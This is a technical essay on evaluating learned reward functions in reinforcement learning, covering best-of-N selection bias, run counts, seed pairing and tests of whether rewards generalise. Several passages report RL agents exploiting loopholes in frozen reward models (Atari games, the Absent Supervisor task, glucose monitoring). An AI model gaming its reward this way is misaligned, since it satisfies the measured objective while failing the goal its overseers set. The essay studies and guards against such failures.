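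Whether Reward A or Reward B is better depends on whether the user can train several policies and compare them. Reward A is better for a user who can train three policies, measure their success reliably and keep the best. When three runs are repeatedly drawn at random from the 20, the best score averages 93.7% for Reward A and 87.2% for Reward B. Reward B is better for a user who trains one policy and has no way to check it, since the average score is 84.0% for Reward B and 74.4% for Reward A.

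The best-of-$N$ figure is useful when the user will train $N$ policies and has a success metric to choose between them. The report should state $N$, use the same $N$ for every reward, and report the total compute for all $N$ runs. As with checkpoints, the evaluator should choose the best policy on one set of episodes and score it on another.

The best run is very weak evidence about the reward itself. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained a language model on maths problems with rewards assigned at random, regardless of which answers were correct. The model started at 13.5% accuracy. The best of 16 runs reached 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. The best model might well score as high on new problems, but anyone who trained a new model on random rewards should expect about 18%.

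### Why the winner needs fresh runs

Choosing the best of several candidate rewards creates the same bias, because which one wins depends on luck in the policy runs as well as the quality of the reward.

Suppose a search produces $K$ candidates and scores each with $r$ policy runs. If true quality and noise are both roughly normal, the winner's average measured lead over the mean candidate is

$$m_K\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{r}}$$

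where $m_K$ is the multiplier for the maximum of $K$ scores, about 1.77 for 16 candidates. On average, only the following share of that lead is real:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_P^2/r}$$

With $\sigma_R = 0.20$, $\sigma_P = 0.10$ and one run per candidate, $\rho$ is 0.8. The best of 16 candidates seems 39 points better than the average candidate and is really 32 points better. If the rewards differ less and training is noisier, with $\sigma_R = 0.05$ and $\sigma_P = 0.20$, the search scores look nearly the same and the winner still seems 36 points better, but its real lead is only 2 points.

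Losses of this size occur in practice. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a language model proposed rewrites of a short text and the system kept the best-scoring one. When the system chose the winner using 16 test items, only 1 to 51% of the winner's measured advantage remained on held-out data. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) reports PPO settings that scored about 71 on the tuning seed and 341 on ten new seeds, on a task where lower scores are better. Choosing settings by their average over five tuning seeds did not help, as they scored 79 on the tuning seeds and 465 on new seeds.

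The remedy is to freeze the winning reward and train new policies on seeds that played no part in choosing it. This separates search-seed performance, the reward's score on the seeds used to choose it, from unseen-seed performance, its score on new ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) does the same for algorithm settings, choosing them on four seeds and reporting results from ten new ones. The competing rewards also need new runs, because comparing one reward's search-seed performance with another's unseen-seed performance would favour the first. Testing the old policies on new episodes is not enough, because their scores would still reflect luck in the original training runs.

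Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, followed two searches through this process. Each tried 120 rewards made of twelve numbers, one search using the optimiser CMA-ES and the other drawing candidates at random. The score was the average success rate over the whole of training on two tasks, with three seeds per task. Metoyer then trained policies on the top three candidates from each search with ten new seeds per task:

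| Search | Search score | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.619 |

All three CMA-ES finalists scored lower on new seeds, as expected when finalists are selected on noisy scores, and the runner-up overtook the best one. The three random-search finalists all scored higher, which this selection effect does not explain. The finalists from each search shared the same new seeds, so an unusually easy or hard set could have shifted all three scores together. The six changes in score are therefore weaker evidence than six independent changes would be.

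Metoyer also used the new scores to choose each search's winner from its finalists, so these scores are still biased by selection, though less than the earlier ones. For the final comparison, Metoyer therefore trained both winners again with 20 more seeds per task. Metoyer points out that even those runs compare two rewards, not two search methods.

Repeating the entire selection procedure measures the method. Wang, Tang and colleagues had a language model write three rewards, tried each for 500 episodes, and then ran full training on the best. They repeated this process ten times, so their results describe the best-of-three procedure rather than one lucky selection. The average success rate was 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor, compared with 58.3% and 31.2% for a single reward without selection. The scores came from the full training runs, so a lucky trial could affect which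 reward they chose but could not directly raise the reported result.

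## How many independent runs are needed

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect, how much scores vary between runs, and how often the evaluator is willing to be wrong. A few runs can show that a reward turns a useless policy into a competent one, but detecting a gain of two percentage points can take about a hundred runs per reward.

### The sample-size formula

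Someone comparing two rewards can report a difference that doesn't exist (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative). By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false positive and a 20% risk of a false negative. The chance of detecting a real difference, here 80%, is the power of the test.

Suppose each reward trains $n$ policies, the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$, and the true difference in mean success rate is $\Delta$. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, derive the required $n$ from this. The test reports a difference when the measured gap exceeds $z_{\alpha/2}$ standard errors, which is 1.96 for a 5% risk. The measured gap varies around $\Delta$, so it exceeds that threshold 80% of the time only if $\Delta$ is a further $z_\beta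 = 0.84$ standard errors above it:

$$\Delta \ge (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies the formula to a standard deviation of 5 points, roughly what Verma saw between training runs of language models. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per reward, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain 99. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs. Reducing the risk of a false negative from 20% to 10% takes about a third more runs.

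The formula treats $\sigma$ as known. Estimating it from the same runs adds about one run per reward to each of these figures. The correction matters more for large differences. For a 10-point gain, the formula gives four runs, but six are needed.

If the two rewards have different spreads, $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$ replaces $2\sigma^2$. In the invented example of the previous section, policies trained on Reward A either mastered the task or failed, with a standard deviation of 37 points, while those trained on Reward B had a standard deviation of only 4 points. Their means were almost ten points apart, yet confirming that difference would take about 120 runs per reward. Comparing the number of failed runs would take only about 40 per reward, because the two rewards differ mainly in how often their runs fail. The evaluator has to choose that measure before seeing the results.

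A result that just passes the 5% threshold is also weaker evidence than it seems. Patterson and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that, under sensible assumptions, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 may be wrong as much as 26% of the time.

### Which spread belongs in the formula

The $\sigma$ in the formula is the standard deviation between independently trained policies. Verma lists other spreads that people mistakenly use instead, such as the variation between checkpoints of one run and the sampling error of the evaluation set. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes the same error in network research, where a student simulates a million packets in one run and reports a sample size of a million. This is usually called pseudoreplication, and the remedy is to reduce each run to one number before calculating anything else.

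Treating episodes as the sample can greatly inflate the false positive rate. Suppose two rewards are equally good, and the policies trained on them have true success rates that vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points. An evaluator trains one policy on each reward, runs 500 episodes with each policy and tests the difference as if the episodes were the sample. The test will report a significant difference 43% of the time instead of 5%, and 79% of the time with 5,000 episodes per policy. The two policies nearly always differ, and extra episodes make that difference easier to detect, but they add no evidence about the rewards.

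Bjarnason and colleagues repeatedly evaluated fixed coding agents and found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that spread, nine evaluations per agent are enough to detect a 2-point difference between two finished agents. Comparing rewards requires the standard deviation across training runs instead. If that were 5 points, detecting the same difference would take 99 runs per reward, and someone who planned nine runs based on the 1.5-point figure would have about a one in eight chance of detecting it.

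### Exact limits for small numbers of runs

Some limits hold however the scores are distributed. A permutation test asks how often a random relabelling of the runs would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Six scores, three from each reward, can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every run on one reward beats every run on the other, two of those 20 divisions are equally extreme, one in each direction. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1. In general it is

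$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

With five runs per reward, the ten scores can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the minimum p-value of a two-sided permutation test is 0.008. A $t$-test can give a lower p-value with three runs, but it assumes that the scores are normally distributed, and three runs are too few to check that.

Comparing many rewards at once removes this margin. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With five runs per reward and more than six comparisons, a permutation test cannot produce a p-value below the corrected threshold.

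A second limit applies when no run fails. If each run fails with probability $f$, all $n$ succeed with probability $(1-f)^n$. The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the value of $f$ for which this equals 0.025:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

If five out of five runs succeed, the upper limit of the exact two-sided 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 52%, so the result is still compatible with a reward that fails in half of all runs. Ruling out a failure rate above 10% at the same confidence level takes 36 runs without a failure.

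| Runs per reward | Smallest p-value in a permutation test | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures | Detectable difference if $\sigma$ is 5 points | Detectable difference if $\sigma$ is 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 71% | 15 points | 46 points |
| 5 | 0.008 | 52% | 10 points | 30 points |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 31% | 6.6 points | 20 points |
| 20 | Below 0.00001 | 17% | 4.5 points | 14 points |
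| 30 | Below 0.00001 | 12% | 3.7 points | 11 points |

The last two columns assume normal scores, a $t$-test and 80% power.

### Evidence from repeated training

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten training runs on a simulated running robot into two groups of five and found a difference between the groups with a p-value of 0.0016, even though all ten runs used the same algorithm and settings. The test covered the whole learning curve, whose points are not independent, so the exact p-value is unreliable. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give a cleaner example from the same task. Two algorithms with the same true performance differed at p = 0.031 with five seeds each, and a bootstrap interval for the difference also excluded zero.

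More recent evidence comes from Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots that have to respect safety limits. They trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each, and measured the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean score:

| Seeds | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 90% on average |
| 3 | 40% on average |
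| 5 | 22% on average |
| 10 | About 5% on the easiest tasks, about 30% on the hardest |
| 20 | Still about 30% on the hardest tasks |

The team settled on ten seeds because the interval narrows only slowly after five. However, much of the earlier narrowing comes from how $t$ intervals behave in small samples, whatever the task. If scores are normally distributed, the half-width falls from 9.0 standard deviations for two runs to 2.5 for three and 1.2 for five. Five seeds are still too few, since an interval of 22% either way is far too wide to separate two similar rewards.

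On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar scores and the next 17 differed from them. The researchers could not have known this from the three-seed results alone. On the hardest tasks, the intervals stayed wide because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful. These scores are returns and safety costs under hand-written rewards, so the percentages do not apply to success rates under learned rewards, but chance agreement between runs and rare failures can occur with any reward.

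Patterson and colleagues studied a case in which about 5% of runs of the algorithm DQN did very badly on a simple navigation task. Their first ten runs included no such failure (the chance of this is 60%), and four of the confidence intervals they calculated from those runs missed the true mean. In this example, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate average. The same numbers may not be enough in other samples, because at a 5% failure rate, 20 runs have a 36% chance of including no failures, and 30 runs have a 21% chance.

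The largest recommendation comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who found in 2021 that median scores across 26 Atari games needed 50 to 100 runs per game. They compared an algorithm with a copy whose scores they had artificially raised. Detecting a 25% increase took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% increase took 100. The median is an unusually noisy summary, and the interquartile mean needed fewer runs, so 50 to 100 is not a general rule for success rates on one task.

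### What three or five runs can support

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues described three to ten runs as the usual practice, and studies of learned rewards still use numbers in that range. The RoboReward evaluation used three runs per reward, and Eureka and RF-Agent used five.

A few runs are enough to show that a policy can learn a task from a reward. If the starting policy succeeds 5% of the time and even one trained policy reaches 80% over many episodes, the reward has worked at least once. A few runs can also show very large differences on tasks where runs agree closely, although with only three runs this means assuming that they don't agree just by chance.

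Even a few runs per task can provide useful evidence when there are many tasks. Eureka's rewards beat the human-written ones on 24 of 29 tasks. If the two kinds of reward were equally good and the tasks were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 1,800 times. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests, because many of the tasks use the same pair of robot hands and so are not fully independent. Still, the evidence that Eureka usually does better on these benchmarks is much stronger than the evidence that it does better on any one task. On RF-Agent's 17 tasks, a method would have to win at least 13 to reach the 5% significance level on the same test.

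Three or five runs are too few to show that a reward is reliable, or to rank two rewards whose success rates on one task differ by a few points. If one reward has a reported success rate of 84% and another 80%, with five runs each, the difference does not establish which is better unless success rates vary by less than about 2 points between runs.

### Pilot runs

An evaluator who doesn't know $\sigma$ can estimate it from a pilot, a small set of runs made before the main experiment. Krishnamachari suggests using about ten seeds for the pilot and deciding then on the smallest improvement worth detecting.

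A pilot gives only a rough estimate of how many runs are needed. If ten runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from 3.4 to 9.1 points, and the number of runs needed to detect a 5-point gain could be anywhere from 8 to 53. With the same standard deviation from only three runs, the interval would extend from 2.6 to 31 points, which makes such a pilot nearly useless. Planning for a larger spread than the pilot shows is prudent, particularly because a pilot can miss rare failures.

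Adding runs until the result becomes significant increases the risk of a false positive. Testing after 5, 10, 15 and 20 runs, and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 13%. The evaluator should fix the final number of runs after the pilot, or use a test designed for repeated looks at the data.

The plan should also include a rule for which runs may be excluded. Krishnamachari recommends writing this rule in advance, never excluding a run because of its score, and reporting how many runs were dropped. Repeating a run that stopped because of a power cut is reasonable, but a run that crashed because the reward produced infinite values is a failure of the reward and belongs in the results.

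### Pairing runs by seed

Two rewards can share training seeds, so that each seed trains one policy on each reward. The evaluator then analyses the difference within each pair. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compares this design with independent seeds. If both rewards have the same spread, and $\rho$ is the correlation between paired scores, the variance of the estimated difference is

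$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

Pairing therefore multiplies the required number of runs by $1-\rho$. At a correlation of 0.5, the 99 runs needed for a 2-point gain become 50, and at 0.9 they become 10. Pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs at zero correlation, and at a negative correlation it requires more runs than independent seeds would.

Sharma tested the idea in an economic simulation in which a government learns a tax policy, with or without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the paired interval for the effect on wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma tentatively suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the government settles into, and that adding a basic income rarely changes the regime.

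Changing a reward function is likely to disrupt training much more. A shared seed may also leave some randomness uncontrolled because machine-learning software is not always deterministic on GPUs, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. Sharing seeds may therefore save few runs when comparing learned rewards. The evaluator can check by calculating the correlation in a pilot, but with ten pairs, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation from −0.2 to 0.9.

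Using one random number generator for the whole program can also destroy the correlation, because a change in how many numbers the agent uses will change what the environment does next. Patterson and colleagues describe two agents that have the same seed but start in different places because their networks differ in size. They recommend separate seeds for the agent and the environment. Krishnamachari recommends generating the environment's random events once and replaying them for both sides of the comparison. For a robot arm, these events could be a fixed list of object positions, one for each training episode.

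With very few runs, pairing can make it impossible to reach the 5% significance level. The exact test for paired data considers every combination of signs for the differences, and five pairs allow only 32 combinations. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, compared with 0.008 for five unpaired runs per reward. The paired test needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level.

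### Screening many rewards and confirming a few

When there are many candidate rewards, the evaluator can train a few policies on each, drop the weaker candidates, and use the remaining runs on the best. Patterson and colleagues recommend a similar two-stage procedure for algorithm settings. With 20 candidates and 100 runs, an evaluator could train five policies on every candidate, or two on each and then 20 new ones on each of the top three. If the standard deviation between runs is 15 points, the second plan reduces the standard error for a finalist from 6.7 points to 3.4. Scoring the finalists only on their new runs also removes the bias from selecting them on their early results.

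Screening works well if the best candidate is much better than the rest. If one reward is 30 points better than 19 equally good others, it will be among the top three after two runs each about 95% of the time. If it is only 10 points better, screening will discard it more than half the time, and the confirmation runs won't include it.

Short training runs reduce the compute needed for screening, but they favour rewards that produce fast early learning. Screening this way would eliminate a reward that leads to slower learning but a better final policy. Running a few candidates for the full budget, including some that scored badly in screening, would show whether early and final scores agree.

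Comparing several rewards with one shared control also reduces the number of runs needed. With $k$ rewards and a fixed total number of runs, these comparisons are most precise when the control gets $\sqrt{k}$ times as many runs as each reward. For four rewards and 60 runs, the control gets 20 runs and each reward gets 10. This design is less suitable if the evaluator mainly wants to compare the rewards with each other.

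### Trading evaluation episodes against runs

Using too few evaluation episodes inflates the measured spread between runs. The table shows how many runs it takes to detect a 5-point difference when true success rates are close to 50% and vary between policies by 5 points.

| Episodes per policy | Runs per reward |
|---|---|
| 10 | 173 |
| 100 | 32 |
| 500 | 19 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Increasing the number of episodes from 10 to 100 saves 141 training runs per reward. Increasing it beyond 500 saves at most three, because extra episodes cannot reduce the variation between policies. An evaluator who calculates $\sigma$ from measured scores should not add episode noise again, since those scores already contain it.

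The best number of episodes depends on costs. If training one policy costs $c_T$, one episode costs $c_E$, and the standard deviations between policies and between single episodes are $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_E$, minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

$$n_E^* = \frac{\sigma_E}{\sigma_P}\sqrt{\frac{c_T}{c_E}}$$

At 50% success, $\sigma_E$ is 50 points. If policies vary by 5 points and one training run uses as much of the budget as 2,500 episodes, the best choice is 500 episodes per policy. If evaluation takes place on a physical robot and one training run uses only as much of the budget as 25 episodes, the best choice falls to 50. The calculation is useless when the budget covers only one training run, because no number of episodes can show how much a second run would differ.

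### When each run is expensive

Training a large language model on a learned reward can cost so much that even five runs are unaffordable, but the results vary no less between runs. The three Greek-language models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, close to Verma's figure of 5. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a 2-point gain would take about 76 runs per reward.

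A few language-model experiments use many seeds, and their results show what experiments with fewer can miss. When Mao and colleagues trained a language model on random rewards, one of the 16 runs accounted for more than 90% of the average gain. A researcher who had made only three of those runs would have had an 81% chance of missing it, and would then probably have concluded that random rewards do almost nothing. The sample-size formula would not have helped, because three similar scores would have suggested a small $\sigma$.

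Reducing the variance can take less compute than adding runs. Verma found that training with model weights stored in a 4-bit format cut the standard deviation between runs to about a third, which reduced the runs needed for one comparison from 56 to about seven. But changing the format also changes the learning context, so the result may not apply to training at full precision. Using a larger evaluation set is a safer way to save compute, since testing a language model usually takes far less than training it. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500.

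Researchers can also train a small model many times and the large one once or twice. The small runs can show how often training fails and whether the difference between two rewards is larger than the noise. The large runs then test whether the results are roughly what researchers predicted from the small runs. This fails if the ranking of the rewards changes with model size, a real risk because a stronger model may find flaws in a reward that a weaker one never reaches. A single large run still supports a claim about the policy it produced, for example that the policy solves 70% of a test set, but it gives no estimate of what the same reward would produce in another run.

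## What task success shows about whether a reward generalises

A high success rate shows that a reward can train good policies with one algorithm, one training budget and one environment. People who keep a learned reward usually want to reuse it under other conditions. A reward can generalise in at least four ways, and success in one does not guarantee success in another, so each needs its own test:

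| What changes | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The policy | Train newly initialised policies on the frozen reward, with the same algorithm, budget and environment |
| The amount of optimisation | Train for several times the original budget, or with a more powerful policy network, and track the success rate |
| The algorithm or its settings | Train with a second algorithm or another discount factor, with a control arm for each |
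| The environment | Move the obstacles, the starting positions or the goal, or alter the robot, and train new policies there |

In the last test, the evaluator has to train a new policy in the changed environment. Running the old policy there would only show whether that policy generalises.

### New policies

The first test, retraining, comes from Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games with reward models learned from demonstrations and simulated preferences. Each reward model kept learning from new comparisons while the agent trained. They then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps.

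The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, even though they trained on a finished reward model and never had to learn from its early, inaccurate versions. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The learned reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward model. During the original training, new comparisons could correct a loophole soon after the agent began to use it, but the new agents trained on a frozen reward model, so their loopholes went uncorrected.

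McKinney and colleagues studied the problem in more detail using HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run forwards. A simulated judge compared short clips by their ground-truth reward. Each reward-learning run collected 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds, and the original policy trained on the current reward between rounds. The team varied this training from 1 million to 8 million steps in total but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards, froze them and trained five new policies on each.

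As the budget grew, the original policies improved but the retrained policies got worse. An evaluator who looked only at the original policies would have chosen the 8-million-step budget, which produced the worst rewards for retraining.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward models had too little data on poor behaviour. With 8 million steps, the original policy ran well for most of training, so most of the clips showed good running. With 1 million steps, the clips ranged more evenly from bad to good. A reward model fitted mostly to good clips may learn to tell good running from slightly better running, but little about how a robot gets from falling over to running. A newly initialised policy starts by behaving poorly, and the reward model has the least data on that behaviour.

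This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not separate it from other explanations. A more direct test would keep the 8-million-step budget, replace some of the comparisons with comparisons of clips from early training, and check whether retraining improves. The effect also did not appear in a 10-by-10 grid where the agent had to reach a corner. There, the retrained policies did slightly better than the originals, and training the original policy for longer did not make them worse.

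### Spurious rewards and ensembles

A second grid shows another way missing data can cause retraining to fail. It has an inside room and an outside room, joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The original policies mostly stayed inside, so few clips came from the outside room. McKinney and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for each learned reward directly, so bad luck in training could not explain a failure.

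With a single reward network, some of these policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The network had assigned high rewards to some outside cells where it had little data, and the new policies went there. With an ensemble of five networks, each fitted to a different resample of the comparisons, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same with or without the ensemble, so this difference could not be detected from their scores.

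A simplified calculation shows why averaging helps. Suppose the outside room has 200 cells, and the network's error in each is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of the 200 errors averages about $2.7\sigma$. If five networks have independent errors, averaging them divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{5}$, and the highest error falls to about $1.2\sigma$. If the best inside reward is truly $2\sigma$ above every outside reward, a single network will rate at least one outside cell above it 99% of the time. The average of five will do so less than 0.1% of the time.

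Real ensembles help less than this because their members have similar designs and learn from overlapping data. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the members share.

### More evidence from retraining

Rewards learned from demonstrations can also fail the retraining test. Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of AIRL in their simulated maze, where returns closer to zero are better. The figures below come from the final version of their paper and differ somewhat from those in its 2020 draft. Each retrained score is an average over nine training seeds.

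| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | Retrained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | – | −5.19 |
| Learned from preferences | – | −5.57 |
| AIRL, reward depends on the state | −5.43 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 |

Both of AIRL's original policies did about as well as policies trained on the ground-truth reward, yet training a new policy on either learned reward failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the movements the original policies made, but not for those of a policy learning from scratch.

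*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a more favourable result. In one experiment, the researchers froze a reward model after pretraining and continued to train the policy on it. The policies matched an oracle in five of seven tasks, including HalfCheetah, but in the Absent Supervisor task they hacked the reward and their performance collapsed. The good results in the robot tasks are consistent with McKinney and colleagues' explanation, because the reward model had learned from random exploration, which contains plenty of poor behaviour. However, this is an easier test than full retraining because the policies did not start afresh.

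Failing the retraining test does not matter to someone who needs a single policy for the exact training environment, because they can keep the original policy and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues make this point, but argue that a method used this way is a technique for learning policies and should not be described as learning a reward function.

### Rewards selected on one training seed

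A search over rewards written by a language model may select one that happens to work well on the training seed used in the search. Cardenoso and Caarls tested for this with their system, LEARN-Opt, and with Eureka. They ran each system's search ten times on each of five tasks, always with the same training seed. They then trained five new policies on each selected reward, one with that seed and four with unseen seeds.

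The table shows LEARN-Opt's results on four of the tasks. The default reward comes with the simulator and was scored on the unseen seeds.

| Task and measure | Default reward | Average of ten searches, search seed | Average of ten searches, unseen seeds | Best of ten, unseen seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant: running speed | 7.04 | 6.27 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
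| Humanoid: running speed | 5.79 | 4.93 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet: share of time with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Each system's rewards did worse on average than the default on all five tasks, but the best of its ten rewards did better than the default on four of them. Someone who runs one search should therefore expect a worse reward than the default. Running ten searches will often produce a better one, provided they can identify the best, but this involves training at least 400 policies.

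The best-of-ten scores are too high, because Cardenoso and Caarls chose the best reward by its score on the same four seeds they report. The scores are also very uncertain. On the cabinet task, the best reward's four runs had a standard deviation of 0.35, so a 95% interval based on Student's $t$ distribution covers everything from 0 to 1. The difference between 0.52 and 0.36 could easily be due to chance.

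LEARN-Opt's average scores were worse on unseen seeds in all four of these tasks, and on the cabinet task the score fell by more than half. Cardenoso and Caarls say this could mean the rewards overfit the search seed. Alternatively, the search seed may have been unusually easy, which they could have checked by training on the default reward with that seed. Eureka's results count against that explanation, since its average scores were worse on the search seed than on unseen seeds in three of the five tasks. But they also show that selecting on a single seed does not always produce a measurable drop.

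Cardenoso and Caarls note that the right measure depends on the goal. Performance on the search seeds is enough for someone who only wants a good policy, because the search has already produced one, but only performance on unseen seeds matters to someone who wants a reusable reward.

### Longer and stronger training

A reward that trains new policies well for the original budget may still fail if training continues, as the overoptimisation curve suggests. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested both conditions. Their method, PBRR, starts from a flawed reward written by a person and learns a correction $g$ from preferences:

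$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. In each round, a simulated judge compares episodes from the current policy with episodes from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. The training objective discourages corrections where the original reward already ranks the episodes correctly.

The team trained newly initialised policies on the repaired rewards in three simulators, with three training seeds each. With the original budget, the new policies were close to optimal in all three. The results of longer training varied:

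| Simulator | Flaw in the original reward | Result of longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Cars raise the average speed by blocking a motorway on-ramp | Performance held up |
| Pandemic mitigation | The reward ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Performance improved |
| Glucose monitoring | The reward puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health | Performance eventually declined |

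All three rewards would have passed a conventional test at the original budget. The glucose result may have the same cause as the failures in the two-room grid, since longer training can lead a policy to behaviour that nobody compared during the repair. Unstable training could also explain it, and a control arm of the same length would help to rule that out. Three runs per simulator are too few to show that failures are rare, even at the original budget.

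Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but the number of steps is only a rough measure of how strongly a policy has optimised the reward. A faster algorithm could reach the harmful stage within that many steps. McKinney and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues of hand-written rewards, in which more capable agents, such as those with larger networks, sometimes scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. Testing a learned reward with two or three network sizes would show whether it has this problem.

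### Why different rewards can produce the same policy

Even a perfect policy does not identify the reward that produced it. Suppose $\Phi(s)$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that the following change to a reward, called potential shaping, never changes which policies are optimal:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the added terms cancel except at the two ends:

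$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state does not depend on the policy, and $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero in a long episode, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also leaves the ranking unchanged. Rewards that differ only in these ways are equivalent as long as the discount factor stays the same.

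Other rewards share an optimal policy only in a particular environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of two rewards, Path and Cliff, in a three-by-three grid. On a dry floor, where every move goes where the agent intends, both rewards lead to the same route. If the floor is slippery, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour, losing 1 per step, to avoid the risk of falling and losing 4. A policy-training test on the dry floor could not distinguish the two rewards, however many runs it used.

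### Other algorithms and settings

The cancellation in potential shaping works only if the learner uses the discount factor that was built into the reward. In this invented example, reaching a goal pays 1 and ends the episode. The potential $\Phi$ is 2 in the square next to the goal and 0 once the episode is over, and the shaping uses a discount factor of 0.99. An agent in that square can finish or wait there forever:

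| Learner's discount factor | Return from finishing | Return from waiting forever | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $1 + 0 - 2 = -1$ | $-0.02/(1-0.99) = -2$ | Finish |
| 0.8 | $1 + 0 - 2 = -1$ | $-0.02/(1-0.8) = -0.1$ | Wait |

Each step of waiting yields $0.99 \times 2 - 2 = -0.02$. One learner therefore learns to finish the task and the other learns to avoid finishing it under the same reward, although the second would finish under the unshaped reward.

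A reward can also depend on its learner in other ways. Booth and colleagues confirmed in experiments that rewards can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings. They also found signs of overfitting when experts designed rewards under conditions meant to resemble normal practice. Designers who test each version with one algorithm and keep what works are fitting the reward to that algorithm. The experts also tended to judge how good each action was in each state separately, although a reinforcement learning algorithm maximises total reward over many steps.

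In a test with a second algorithm, the rewards should first be rescaled to suit it. Ibarz and colleagues found their algorithm so sensitive to scale that they regularly adjusted the reward model's outputs to a standard deviation of 0.05. An algorithm that needs larger rewards could fail with the same reward model just because its outputs were too small. Rescaling them doesn't change the optimal policy, so this failure would be easy to fix and would not show that the reward was wrong.

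Ibarz and colleagues used a very different algorithm from Christiano and colleagues, learned new reward models with it, and got comparable results. This is evidence that the reward-learning method works with both algorithms, but it does not show that a reward learned with one can train policies with the other.

### Other environments

A reward that depends on actions can fail when the environment changes. Suppose a robot learns a reward in a maze where it must go around the left side of a wall to reach the goal. The learned reward may include shaping that favours "left" because that action brought the robot closer to the goal. If someone then blocks the left side, the robot still gets a reward for choosing "left", and a new policy may learn to push against the wall.

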